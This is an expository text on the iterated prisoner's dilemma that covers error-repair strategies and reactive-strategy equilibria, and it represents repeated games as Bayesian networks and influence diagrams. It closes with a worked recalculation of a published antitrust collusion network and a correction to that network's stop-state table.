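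Seeing each other's intentions helps players cooperate. In an experiment led by Rand and Fudenberg, players' moves sometimes differed from the ones they had chosen, but each player could see what the other had meant to do. People cooperated about as much as they did in games without mistakes.

Which repair works better also depends on the other players. In the tournaments and simulations in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995), generosity did better against players who had not adapted to mistakes, and contrition did better against players who had. Boerlijst and colleagues started populations with constant defection and let them evolve rules that could use standing, in endless games with rare slips. With T raised to 5.5, 79 of 100 populations ended up with contrite tit-for-tat or close variants of it.

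People who seem to play tit-for-tat may be using a rule with a more credible threat. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalyzed data from Fudenberg and colleagues and included a rule they call Payback, which resembles tit-for-tat but can be sustained in equilibrium. Payback accounts for most of the support that the original analysis gave to tit-for-tat.

### Win-stay lose-shift

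Win-stay lose-shift cooperates only after a round in which both players made the same move, so it needs no record of standing. After Ann's slip their moves differ, so both defect in the next round. Since those moves match, both then return to cooperating. They also recover if one of them only imagines a defection, so the rule corrects errors of perception as well as slips.

The punishment, however, is a single round of mutual defection. A player who defects on purpose gets T and then P, where cooperating would have brought R twice. The rule deters this only if T + δP ≤ R + δR, or

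δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With the standard payoffs, the right-hand side is 1, so the rule never deters defection in a game that may stop. If T were 4 instead of 5, the rule would deter defection when δ is at least 1/2.

The table compares the rules at δ = 0.8, counting expected points from the slip onwards:

| Rule that both follow | What follows the slip | Player who slipped | Other player |
|---|---|---|---|
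| Tit-for-tat | Alternating retaliation | 13.89 | 11.11 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, α_D = 1/6 | Alternation until someone forgives | 15.00 | 12.00 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One retaliation | 14.60 | 13.60 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | One round of mutual defection | 15.40 | 10.40 |
| Grim trigger | Permanent mutual defection | 9.00 | 4.00 |

Under win-stay lose-shift, a player who defects by mistake expects more than the 15 points for steady cooperation, so players would gain by defecting on purpose. Under grim trigger, the threat of punishment is credible, but one accidental defection ends cooperation for the rest of the game. Contrite tit-for-tat leaves the two players with the highest combined score after a mistake.

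Win-stay lose-shift also does badly against a constant defector. It tries cooperation again after every round of mutual defection, so it averages half a point a round, while tit-for-tat gets 1 point in every round but the first. Yet the rule did well in simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1993, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Rules could respond to both players' last moves, and 90 percent of the runs reached steady cooperation. Rules close to win-stay lose-shift dominated about 92 percent of those runs.

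### Equilibria and learning among reactive strategies

Generous tit-for-tat is one of many reactive strategies that can be in equilibrium with themselves. In *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026) find all of them for games in which each player's payoff is the sum of two parts, one depending on the player's own move and the other on the rival's. A prisoner's dilemma has this form if T + S = R + P. Cooperating then lowers the player's own payoff by c = T − R and raises the rival's by b = R − S, whatever the rival does. They assume an endless, undiscounted game in which players care only about their average payoff.

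Applied to the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem gives these equilibria:

- Both players always cooperate if α_C = 1 and α_D ≤ 1 − c/b. Tit-for-tat belongs here, provided that both players open with cooperation.
- Both players end up defecting if α_D = 0 and α_C ≤ c/b.
- If α_C − α_D = c/b, every possible opponent earns the same average, so no reply is better than any other.

The limit on forgiveness in the first line is the one derived above with δ = 1. The theorem doesn't cover the standard payoffs, since 5 + 0 ≠ 3 + 1. An earlier article, *Reactive Strategies* (2021), covers two-move games without requiring these sums to be equal, also for long-run averages. It leaves out tit-for-tat because it considers only equilibria with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

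The main advance by Lesigang and colleagues is that the theorem allows any finite number of moves. They simulated a population of 100 players who tended to copy successful rules and could also choose a moderate form of cooperation, which reduced their own payoff less than full cooperation did. In most of the equilibria that appeared, players following the same rule used only one move against each other. Moderate cooperation was the most common move when full cooperation brought little extra benefit, and full cooperation became the most common as its benefit rose.

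We can't tell from a list of equilibria which one players will reach. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulate 2,500 learners that start with random values of α_C and α_D. At each step, every learner adjusts both numbers in the direction that would most increase its average payoff against the whole population. The game is again endless and undiscounted, with b = 1 and c = 1/2, and each learner keeps at least a 0.1 percent chance of making either move.

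The population ended in constant defection when all learners adjusted at the same rate. When their rates varied, it approached generous tit-for-tat, with α_D near 1 − c/b = 1/2.

The reason is how strongly rivals respond. Each extra round in which I cooperate lowers my payoff by c and raises it by b(α_C − α_D), where α_C and α_D are my rival's. I gain only if my rival's α_C − α_D is greater than c/b. In a random population the average difference is zero, so everyone cooperates less, and forgiveness falls to its minimum. If learning rates vary, some slow learners still have a high α_C at that point and so play much like tit-for-tat. They make cooperation worthwhile for the others, and the population recovers. Forgiveness then rises until α_C − α_D falls to c/b, where further changes no longer affect anyone's payoff.

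Wolfe and Plotkin show that disturbing even one learner can unsettle a population at generous tit-for-tat. In 500 simulations with random disturbances, populations with varied rates always recovered, while those with a uniform rate never did. But a uniform population reached a similar state when small random errors entered its adjustments, so cooperation does not require varied rates.

A chance that the game ends after each round would make cooperation harder for these learners. Each extra round of cooperation would return only δb(α_C − α_D), because the game might end before the rival responds. With b = 2c, the highest probability with which a player could safely forgive a defection would fall from 1/2 in the endless game to 3/8 at δ = 0.8, and to 0 at δ = 1/2.

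## Drawing a repeated game as a graph

Game theorists usually draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree. Each fork belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is a move, and the payoffs are at the tips. *Repeated Games*, by Leyton-Brown and Wright, shows a tree with 16 tips for two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each round has four possible results, so n rounds have 4ⁿ complete histories, or 256 for four rounds and more than a million for ten.

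If the game stops at random, the tree also needs a chance node after every round, and it is infinite because the game can run to any length. Garrido-Merchán treats the whole history as the state of the game, and notes that this description is exact but doesn't help compute a solution, since the number of states grows exponentially.

Most of the game tree's growth is repetition. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, his fifth move depends only on Ann's fourth, yet the tree shows that fifth move in at least 256 places. A graph with one node for each move, instead of one for each history, avoids the repetition.

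### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of random variables joined by arrows. The variables with arrows into a node are its *parents*, and each node has a *conditional probability table*, which gives the node's probabilities for each setting of its parents. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. As Gal and Pfeffer (2008), in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, set out, the probability of any complete outcome is the product of one entry from each table:

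P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Suppose Ann and Ben both use reactive strategies for four rounds. The network has eight nodes, A₁ to A₄ for Ann's moves and B₁ to B₄ for Ben's, and an arrow runs from each move to the other player's next move. If Ben plays tit-for-tat, the table for each of his moves after the first is:

| Ann's last move | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
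|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |

Each opening move needs one probability, and each of the six later moves needs two. These 14 numbers determine the probabilities of all 256 histories, while listing those probabilities directly would take 255 numbers. If Ann tosses a fair coin for each move and Ben plays tit-for-tat, multiplying the probabilities of the moves in each history gives 1/16 for 16 histories and zero for the other 240.

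Leaving out arrows makes the description of the game shorter. A missing arrow means that once you know a node's parents, no other earlier variable helps you predict that node. For example, there is no arrow from B₁ to B₃, so if you know Ann's second move, Ben's first move doesn't help you predict his third.

The two moves are still related. Suppose both players use (0.9, 0.1) and you can see only Ben's moves. If he cooperates in round one, Ann probably cooperates in round two, and then he probably cooperates in round three. His chance of doing so is 0.82, compared with 0.18 if he defected in round one.

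*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives the general test, called *d-separation*. Knowing a variable in the middle of a chain of arrows blocks the connection between the two ends, and so does knowing a common cause. Knowing a common effect connects its causes. If Ann and Ben each toss a coin to choose their first move, the moves are independent, but once you learn that they scored the same in that round, you can infer either move from the other.

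### Adding decisions and payoffs

A Bayesian network can describe how Ann plays but not how she ought to play. An *influence diagram* adds decision nodes, usually drawn as rectangles, and utility nodes, usually drawn as diamonds. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the diagram's invention to the mid-1970s. A utility node gives the points a player earns for each combination of its parents' values, and the player tries to maximise the expected total.

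A decision node has no table at first, because the player has to fill it in. The arrows into the node determine which rows the table has. An arrow from a variable into Ann's decision node means that she sees that variable before she chooses. Without the arrow, she doesn't see the variable, so her choice can't depend on it.

How much an arrow like this helps a player depends on the game. In a single prisoner's dilemma, Ann gains nothing by seeing Ben's move first, since she defects either way. Swapping the two lowest payoffs, so that S = 1 and P = 0, turns the game into chicken. If Ben is equally likely to make either move and Ann can't see which, she averages 2.5 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. An arrow from Ben's move to her decision lets her see his move and do the opposite, which raises her average to 3.

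A completed table for a decision node is a *decision rule*. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) points out that a decision rule has the same form as a conditional probability table, so choosing a rule turns the decision node into a chance node. When every decision has a rule, the diagram is a Bayesian network again.

### How much the players remember

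Influence diagrams usually assume *perfect recall*, so each decision has arrows from all the player's earlier decisions and everything the player saw when making them. In round three Ann has seen four moves, so her table has 16 rows, which she can fill in with cooperation or defection in 65,536 ways. If the only arrow comes from Ben's last move, the table has two rows and she can fill it in only four ways: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its reverse.

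*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) treats such missing arrows as forgetting. Tit-for-tat therefore fits two drawings, one in which Ann remembers every earlier move but chooses to respond only to Ben's last one, and another in which she remembers only that move. She plays the same way in both, but in the second she couldn't switch to grim trigger.

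Fox and colleagues also consider players who use one decision rule at several nodes because they can't tell which decision they are facing. A player who fixes a single pair (α_C, α_D) for the whole match is in this position. Against tit-for-tat in a ten-round game, such a player can't cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, because that requires knowing which round it is. With a constant δ, the restriction doesn't lower the player's best expected payoff against tit-for-tat if the player can choose the opening move freely. The player can still always cooperate, always defect or alternate, and one of those is always a best reply.

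Fox and colleagues show that forgetting can even leave some games with no Nash equilibrium if the players randomise separately at each decision. The repeated prisoner's dilemma still has one, because it is always an equilibrium for both players to defect every round, which requires no memory.

### One decision-maker or two

The simpler way to draw a game gives decision nodes to only one player. The rival's moves are chance nodes, and their probability tables contain the decision-maker's beliefs about the rival. Mortera, Vicard and Vergari draw a one-round dilemma between two firms this way in *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks for a Decision Support System for Antitrust Enforcement* (2013). One firm decides, and the other is modelled as equally likely to cooperate or defect because the first firm doesn't know what it will do. With the standard payoffs, cooperating would earn the deciding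 firm 1.5 points on average and defecting would earn 3.

Mortera and colleagues add that, because the game is symmetric, the other firm's best choice is the same and the two choices form a Nash equilibrium. This holds in the prisoner's dilemma because defection is better against either move. Symmetry alone does not guarantee it, because a best reply to a belief is part of an equilibrium only if the belief is correct. In the game of chicken above, two players who each expect the other to choose by coin toss would both defect and get 0, and either could have gained a point by cooperating instead.

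In Koller and Milch's *multi-agent influence diagram*, every player has decision nodes and utility nodes. Tit-for-tat is then one of the decision rules Ben can choose, whereas in the simpler diagram it is a table the analyst fixed in advance.

| | One player decides | Every player decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's moves | Chance nodes | Decision nodes |
| Tit-for-tat | A fixed table | One of Ben's possible rules |
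| Solution | Ann's best reply to her beliefs | A Nash equilibrium |
| Would Ben want to play tit-for-tat? | Outside the model | Part of the problem |

At δ = 0.6, for example, solving the single-player diagram correctly gives alternation as Ann's best response to tit-for-tat, but the diagram does not show whether Ben would keep to his rule while she alternated. It assumes that he will retaliate after a defection, even if he would do better to forgive. Testing whether that retaliation is credible requires the multi-agent diagram, for which Hammond and colleagues define subgames and subgame perfect equilibrium.

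You can, though, use the simpler diagram twice to test whether two rules are in equilibrium. First you fix Ben's rule, which turns his decisions into chance nodes, and check that Ann's rule is a best reply to it. Then you fix Ann's rule and check Ben's the same way.

Koller and Milch's diagrams can be far smaller than trees. In their main example, landowners along a new road each decide what to build, knowing only a private fact about their own land and what stands immediately to the north. With 34 landowners, the tree would have 3⁶⁸ tips, but their algorithm found an equilibrium in about 80 minutes. The algorithm splits the game into small pieces by finding decisions that can be optimised without knowing the rules used at certain other decisions.

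The repeated prisoner's dilemma benefits less. Ten rounds need only 20 decision nodes, but with perfect recall every node has arrows from all earlier rounds, so each player's table for round ten has 4⁹, or 262,144, rows. The algorithm would solve the last round first and work backwards, because the players have already seen all earlier moves and need only predict the current and later ones. This is backward induction, which requires the game to have a last round.

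### Players who disagree about each other

Ann may think that Ben plays tit-for-tat while Ben thinks that Ann always defects. For such cases, Gal and Pfeffer connect several influence diagrams, which they call blocks, into a *network of influence diagrams*. Each block represents one way of seeing the game. A special chance node gives one player's estimate of the probability that another player is using a particular block to make a decision.

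A block can represent a rival in two ways. In *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, a chance node for the rival's move represents an automaton that follows a fixed rule, while a decision node represents a player who works out a best reply. Ann's view of Ben would contain a tit-for-tat table, and Ben's view of Ann would contain a table that always gives defection. If both are certain of these views and δ = 0.8, Ann opens with cooperation and Ben with defection. Each move is a best reply to what that player believes, but Ben's defection gives Ann strong reason to doubt that he plays tit-for-tat.

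A player may also fail to follow their own best response, so Gal and Pfeffer's equilibrium gives two strategies for each decision, the *best response* and the *actually played* strategy. Together they can describe a player who is committed to tit-for-tat. After Ann's slip at δ = 0.8, Ben's best response is to forgive her, but he actually defects.

Gal and Pfeffer explicitly drop the assumption of a common prior, under which players' beliefs differ only because they have seen different evidence. In one of their examples, a baseball manager is sure that a runner is slow but gives a probability of 0.8 that the opposing manager thinks the runner is fast. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) nevertheless describes Gal and Pfeffer's networks as assuming a common prior.

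In Foxabbott and colleagues' own diagrams, players can also disagree about the structure of the game, so Ann could expect a random stop while Ben expects exactly ten rounds. They prove that Nash equilibria still exist under suitable conditions but consider them unrealistic here, because each player would have to respond to a strategy that they may have no reason to expect. They instead stop the chain of beliefs about beliefs at some depth, find best replies there and work back up to the actual players.

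### Copying one round through time

Every round of a repeated game has the same structure, so you can draw one round and copy it. If Ann plays against Ben, who uses tit-for-tat, round t has three nodes: Ann's decision Aₜ, Ben's move Bₜ and Ann's points Uₜ. Arrows run from both moves to the points. Representing tit-for-tat requires only one arrow between rounds, from Aₜ to Bₜ₊₁, with the table given earlier. Round one needs its own table for Ben, in which he cooperates with probability 1.

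Ten rounds now take 30 nodes, and each further round adds three. The single arrow between rounds shows why Ann can ignore most of the past. The drawing omits the perfect-recall arrows, but Mortera and colleagues' software adds them automatically. These extra arrows enlarge the calculation but can't improve Ann's result against this rival.

Other rules need other arrows:

| Ben's rule | Parents of his next move | Rows in the table |
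|---|---|---|
| Always defect | None | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Ann's last move | 2 |
| Grim trigger or win-stay lose-shift | Both players' last moves | 4 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Ann's last two moves | 4 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | Both players' standing | 4 |

Contrite tit-for-tat also needs two extra nodes in each round to keep track of standing, with arrows from the previous round's standings and moves.

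### The stop state

A tree can have short branches for short games. A diagram contains the same nodes every time, so if play ends after round three, the nodes for round four still need values. Koller and Milch warn that a careless diagram of such an uneven game can be exponentially larger than its tree. For the random stopping rule, however, one extra node per round is enough. Call it Gₜ, with the values "on" and "stopped". Play is always on in round one, and afterwards the table is:

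| This round | Next round on | Next round stopped |
|---|---|---|
| On | δ | 1 − δ |
| Stopped | 0 | 1 |

An arrow from Gₜ to Uₜ sets the points to 0 whenever play has stopped.

The second row makes "stopped" an *absorbing state*, one that the game never leaves. If there were no arrow from Gₜ to Gₜ₊₁ and each round after the first had a 0.8 chance of being on, play could stop after round one and start again, so round three would take place with probability 0.8 instead of 0.64. Ten copies would contain 8.2 rounds of play on average instead of 4.46. With more copies, the incorrect average would grow without limit, while the correct one approaches five.

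Ann knows that the current round is on, but no information arrow should run from Gₜ₊₁ to her decision in round t. If she could see whether another round was coming, she could cooperate with a tit-for-tat player until the last round and defect there. At δ = 0.8 this would earn her 17 points instead of 15.

### Solving the whole chain at once

When both players follow fixed rules, the copies form a *Markov chain*, a process in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state. You can then add up the points from all future rounds without drawing each round.

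List the states in which the game is still on. Let r be the column of expected points in the current round, one entry for each state, and let M be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state if play continues. The expected totals V satisfy

V = r + δMV,

because a player gets the current round's points and then, with probability δ, the total from the next state. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − δM)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and so

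V = (I − δM)⁻¹r.

The stopped state has value 0, and we leave it out of the matrix. Its equation would be V = 0 + V, which any number satisfies, so the matrix would have no inverse if we included it. Without it, the inverse exists whenever δ is below 1.

Take a tit-for-tat player against someone who tosses a fair coin for every move, with δ = 0.8. The state is tit-for-tat's next move. When tit-for-tat cooperates it earns 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, and when it defects it earns 5 or 1, an average of 3. The coin decides the next state, so every entry of M is 0.5. The matrix I − 0.8M and its inverse are:

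| | I − 0.8M: C | I − 0.8M: D | Inverse: C | Inverse: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From C** | 0.6 | −0.4 | 3 | 2 |
| **From D** | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |

Tit-for-tat starts in state C, so its expected score is 3 × 1.5 + 2 × 3 = 10.5 points. The 3 and the 2 are entries of the inverse. They are the average numbers of rounds that tit-for-tat spends cooperating and defecting when it starts from C, and they add up to the expected length of five rounds.

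The coin-flipper averages 4 points when tit-for-tat cooperates and 0.5 when it defects, for a total of 3 × 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 13. It beats tit-for-tat by an average of 2.5 points, half of T − S, because it defects in the last round half the time. Always defecting against the coin-flipper would earn an average of 15.

The same method works for any two rules that depend only on the last round, if the states are the four possible results of a round. For two tit-for-tat players, it reproduces the totals for Ann and Ben after a slip.

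### Counting the stop twice

A random stop and a discount factor have the same effect on expected totals, so it is easy to count the stop twice. A stop node in the diagram already gives round t a weight of δ^(t−1). Also discounting the points by δ per round makes the weight δ^(2(t−1)), as if the continuation probability were δ².

Counting the chance of another round twice turns δ = 0.8 into 0.64. The expected score for each of two steady cooperators then appears to be 8.33 points instead of 15, and tit-for-tat's expected score against the coin-flipper appears to be 5.5 instead of 10.5. With the standard payoffs, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself only if δ is at least 2/3, so it meets the condition at 0.8 but seems to fail it at 0.64. The analyst would wrongly reject it for every δ from 0.67 to 0.81. A separate discount factor belongs in the diagram only if the players are impatient as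 well as uncertain about the next round.

A smaller discrepancy comes from how the first round is counted. Leyton-Brown and Wright's formula for a discounted total multiplies even the first round's payoff by the discount factor, which fits a game that may end before anyone moves. Under this formula, two cooperators would expect 12 points at δ = 0.8. Every total is smaller by the same factor than the total from a diagram in which the first round is certain, so the best strategy is the same.

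### Cutting the copies off

Software that works with a drawn network can handle only a finite number of copies. After n rounds, play is still on with probability δⁿ, and from there a player can expect at most T points in each of 1/(1 − δ) further rounds. If no payoff is negative, cutting the diagram off after n copies therefore lowers a total by at most

δⁿT/(1 − δ).

For tit-for-tat against the coin-flipper at δ = 0.8, the actual error is a little under half of this limit:

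| Copies | Computed total | Points missing | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.89 | 4.61 | 10.24 |
| 10 | 9.29 | 1.21 | 2.68 |
| 20 | 10.37 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 30 | 10.49 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

To guarantee an error below 0.01 points with the standard payoffs, you need 36 copies at δ = 0.8, 81 at δ = 0.9 and 1,077 at δ = 0.99. The matrix for tit-for-tat against the coin-flipper has two rows in every case.

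Cutting the diagram short can also change which move looks best for a player who is still choosing. Against tit-for-tat at δ = 0.6, Ann's best opening move is cooperation in a diagram with two copies but defection in the full game. She can trust the comparison once the computed payoff gap between her two opening moves exceeds the largest possible error. Ten copies are enough here, because the gap is about 0.12 points and the error is at most 0.08.

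Adding more copies doesn't solve the problem if both players choose their moves, because the final copy is a known last round, and backward induction then rules out cooperation in every copy.

The remedy is to replace the missing rounds with a final payoff equal to what they are worth. If Ben's rule is fixed, the value equations supply the number, and even a single copy then gives exactly the right answer. When both players choose, the rounds after the cut have many equilibria, and the analyst has to pick one. Suppose δ = 0.8 and the players will use grim trigger after the cut, so that the future is worth 15 points to each after mutual cooperation and 5 after anything else. Multiplying by 0.8 and adding the current round's points gives Ann these totals:

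| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 15 | 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 9 | 5 |

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of this one-round game. If the analyst instead assumes that both players will always defect after the cut, later rounds add 4 points to every entry of the original table, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

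## A published network with a tit-for-tat rival and a stop node

Mortera, Vicard and Vergari (2013) combine most of these parts in a network about collusion between two firms. The network repeats the same structure in each round, gives the rival a fixed tit-for-tat table and includes a node that can stop the game. The probability of a stop comes from the Italian antitrust authority's records. The network has only four rounds, so readers can check its results by hand.

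### Two firms and one template

The firms sell in the same market. A firm cooperates by keeping its price as high as a monopolist would, and defects by undercutting the other. Mortera and colleagues use two sets of payoffs:

| Products | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 150 | 100 | 0 | −10 |
| Differentiated | 160 | 150 | 100 | 50 |

If the products are identical, customers buy from whichever firm is cheaper, so two firms that undercut each other end up selling at cost and make no profit. If the products differ, each firm keeps some loyal customers, so mutual defection still pays 100, and undercutting a cooperative rival earns only 10 more than cooperating with it.

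The network is an *object-oriented Bayesian network*. In *Object-Oriented Bayesian Networks* (2013, a reissue of a 1997 conference paper), Koller and Pfeffer compare building a large network by hand to programming with logic circuits. The modeller has to copy a part to reuse it, and make any later correction in every copy. Their solution, taken from object-oriented programming, is to define a *class*, a template with its own nodes and tables, and create as many *instances* of it as the problem needs. Each instance takes in values through input nodes and passes values on through output nodes. A change to the class changes every instance, and the software can do part of the calculation once for the class and reuse the result.

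In the collusion network, the class is one round of the game:

| Node | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Firm1 | Chance | The rival's move this round: defect, cooperate or stop |
| Firm2 | Decision | The deciding firm's move: defect or cooperate |
| U2 | Utility | Firm2's profit this round |
| delta | Chance | The continuation probability, from a list of plausible values |
| stop? | Chance | 0 if another round follows, 1 if the game stops |
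| Firm1* | Chance | The rival's move next round: defect, cooperate or stop |

Firm1* is the output node. An arrow carries its value unchanged into the next instance, where it becomes Firm1. In the first round Firm1 can't be "stop", so the game always starts.

Mortera and colleagues write that Firm1 influences Firm2's decision. If this influence is an information arrow, Firm2 sees its rival's move before choosing its own, although the firms are supposed to move simultaneously. This doesn't affect the tit-for-tat results below, because Firm2 can predict a tit-for-tat rival's move from its own previous move.

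The table for Firm1* encodes both tit-for-tat and the stop:

| Firm1* | stop? = 0, Firm2 defects | stop? = 0, Firm2 cooperates | stop? = 1, Firm2 defects | stop? = 1, Firm2 cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the game continues, Firm1* copies Firm2. If it stops, Firm1* is "stop" whatever Firm2 did. The opening move needs a separate setting. The article instructs readers to set Firm1* to "cooperate" in the first instance, but this would make the rival cooperate in round two even if Firm2 defected in round one. The published results fit only if the setting applies to Firm1, the rival's move in round one.

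### The authority takes the place of the die

In the full model, a second network replaces delta and the stop? node. It estimates how likely the authority is to intervene, and an intervention counts as a stop.

The data cover the authority's merger cases from 1991 to 2003 and contain 6,920 observations. Each observation is a market that a merger affected, so a merger between firms that compete in three markets counts three times. An earlier study, *Merger Control in Italy 1995-2003* (La Noce, Bolasco and colleagues, 2006), used text analysis to build a database from the authority's written decisions and fitted a regression model to it. Mortera and colleagues instead used an algorithm to search for dependencies among eight features of each case and the authority's decision. They ruled out some arrows in advance, including any from the decision back to the market.

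One of these features is the rise in the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. If two firms with 20 and 25 percent of a market merge and nothing else changes, the index rises by 2 × 20 × 25, or 1,000 points. Entering facts about a market changes the estimated chance of intervention a great deal:

| Facts entered | Chance of intervention |
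|---|---|
| None | 0.0189 |
| Entry barriers | 0.5790 |
| Entry barriers, index rises by 100 to 500 | 0.7741 |
| Entry barriers, index rises by 1,000 or more | 0.9435 |
| The same, with strong buyers | 0.2915 |
| Entry barriers, market share of at least 40%, strong buyers | 0.514 |

The higher figures are based on few cases. Only about 2 percent of the markets, around 143 observations, had entry barriers, and far fewer can have had both barriers and a large rise in the index. The table for the index alone has 18,360 entries, nearly three for every observation. Mortera and colleagues gave a small starting probability to combinations that never occurred, so that none would be impossible.

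The fall from 0.9435 to 0.2915 warrants particular caution. Mortera and colleagues remark that strong buyers can offset both entry barriers and a large rise in concentration, but they don't list buyer power among the features that directly affect intervention. In the network, buyer power can affect intervention only through what it implies about other features, such as market share, and data on those relationships are the scarcest.

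### What the network recommends

The full model has four instances of the round and four of the authority's network. For each opening move, the software reports Firm2's expected total earnings if it plays optimally afterwards.

With identical products and no facts about the market, Firm2 expects 443.40 if it opens with cooperation and 385.47 if it opens with defection. If there are entry barriers and a large rise in the index, the chance of intervention is 0.9435. Firm2 should then open with defection, because it expects 394.72 from defecting and 350.93 from cooperating. If there are also strong buyers, the chance of intervention falls to 0.2915 and cooperation is again the better opening, with an expected total of 416.14.

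With differentiated products and no evidence entered, opening with cooperation earns 601.33 and opening with defection earns 513.21. Mortera and colleagues find the two openings almost equal even at 0.9435.

### Rebuilding the totals

The following recalculation uses only the article's own tables. Let s be the chance of intervention after round one, and take the payoffs for identical products. To reproduce the published totals, the later rounds must keep the ordinary chance of 0.0189, so each of those interventions fails to happen with probability 0.9811. Firm2's best plan after each opening is then:

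| Round | Chance that Firm1 is playing | Firm2 opens with cooperation | Firm2 opens with defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Cooperates, earns 100 | Defects, earns 150 |
| 2 | 1 − s | Cooperates, earns 100 | Cooperates, earns −10 |
| 3 | 0.9811 | Cooperates, earns 100 | Cooperates, earns 100 |
| 4 | 0.9811 | Defects, earns 150 | Defects, earns 150 |

Multiplying each profit by the chance that Firm1 is playing gives

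cooperate: 100 + 100(1 − s) + 0.9811 × 250

defect: 150 − 10(1 − s) + 0.9811 × 250.

For differentiated products, the same plans give 150 + 150(1 − s) + 0.9811 × 310 and 160 + 50(1 − s) + 0.9811 × 310. The formulas match every published total to within rounding:

| Products | s | Published: cooperate / defect | Recalculated: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.0189 | 443.40 / 385.47 | 443.39 / 385.46 |
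| Identical | 0.2915 | 416.14 / not given | 416.13 / 388.19 |
| Identical | 0.514 | 394 / 390 | 393.88 / 390.42 |
| Identical | 0.9435 | 350.93 / 394.72 | 350.93 / 394.71 |
| Differentiated | 0.0189 | 601.33 / 513.21 | 601.31 / 513.20 |
| Differentiated | 0.9435 | "almost equal" | 462.62 / 466.97 |

Mortera and colleagues describe the four copies as a three-stage game with uncertainty about the next stage, but all four rounds have payoffs. The payoff is 0 in a stopped round, and the model has no separate discount factor, so it doesn't count the stop twice. Facts about the market entered in the first instance affect only the first chance of intervention.

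The last of these is hard to defend, because entry barriers don't disappear after one round. If s is 0.87 and the products are differentiated, cooperation earns 3 more than defection in the network. If the chance is instead 0.87 after every round and a stop is permanent, defection earns 174.9 and cooperation 172.7. None of the published scenarios falls in the range where this changes which choice earns more.

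### A stop that lasts for one round

The recalculation also shows a mistake in the table for Firm1*. When s is 0.9435, the authority almost certainly intervenes after round one, so Firm1 has only a 0.0565 chance of playing in round two. Yet the table gives it a 0.9811 chance of playing in round three.

This is because Firm1* has only two parents, stop? (or the authority's intervention, in the full model) and Firm2. It doesn't depend on whether Firm1 has already stopped, so a stop cancels only the next round. Firm2 still makes a move in the cancelled round, at no cost, and Firm1 returns in the following round and copies that move. At s = 0.9435, the firms play 3.02 rounds on average, compared with 1.17 if a stop were permanent.

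"Stop" has to be an absorbing state, and making Firm1 a parent of Firm1* is enough to achieve this:

| Firm1 now | stop? | Firm2 now | Firm1*: defect | Firm1*: cooperate | Firm1*: stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 or 1 | Either move | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Defect or cooperate | 1 | Either move | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Defect or cooperate | 0 | Defect | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect or cooperate | 0 | Cooperate | 0 | 1 | 0 |

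Written out in full, this table has 12 combinations of parent values, compared with four in the original. In the full model, the authority's intervention again replaces the "stop?" node.

With the corrected table, round three takes place only if round two did, and round four only if round three did. For identical products the totals are now

cooperate: 100 + (1 − s)(100 + 0.9811 × 100 + 0.9811² × 150)

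defect: 150 + (1 − s)(−10 + 0.9811 × 100 + 0.9811² × 150).

| Products | s | Permanent stop: cooperate | Permanent stop: defect | Cooperation's lead, with either table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.0189 | 436.02 | 378.10 | 57.92 |
| Identical | 0.2915 | 342.66 | 314.72 | 27.94 |
| Identical | 0.514 | 266.45 | 262.99 | 3.46 |
| Identical | 0.9435 | 119.35 | 163.14 | −43.79 |
| Differentiated | 0.0189 | 592.65 | 504.54 | 88.11 |
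| Differentiated | 0.9435 | 175.49 | 179.84 | −4.35 |

The mistake is small when the probability of intervention is low, but at 0.9435 the published total for cooperation is almost three times too high. The mistake doesn't change cooperation's lead over defection, which is 60 − 110s for identical products and 90 − 100s for differentiated products.

The lead stays the same because Firm2 cooperates in round two after either opening. Tit-for-tat then responds only to that move, so the two plans earn the same from round three onwards. The correction reduces the value of those later rounds equally for both plans. The difference between the openings comes entirely from rounds one and two, which were already correct in the table. Defecting gains 50 in round one and loses 110 in round two, if that round happens.

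This is the condition derived earlier for a single defection against tit-for-tat, δ(R − S) ≥ T − R, with 1 − s in place of δ. Firm2 should open with cooperation if s is below 6/11 (about 0.55) when the products are identical, or below 0.9 when they are differentiated. The article reports that entry barriers alone, with s at 0.5790, make defection better when the products are identical but not when they are differentiated. The formulas agree, giving cooperation a lead of −3.69 in the first case and 32.1 in the second.

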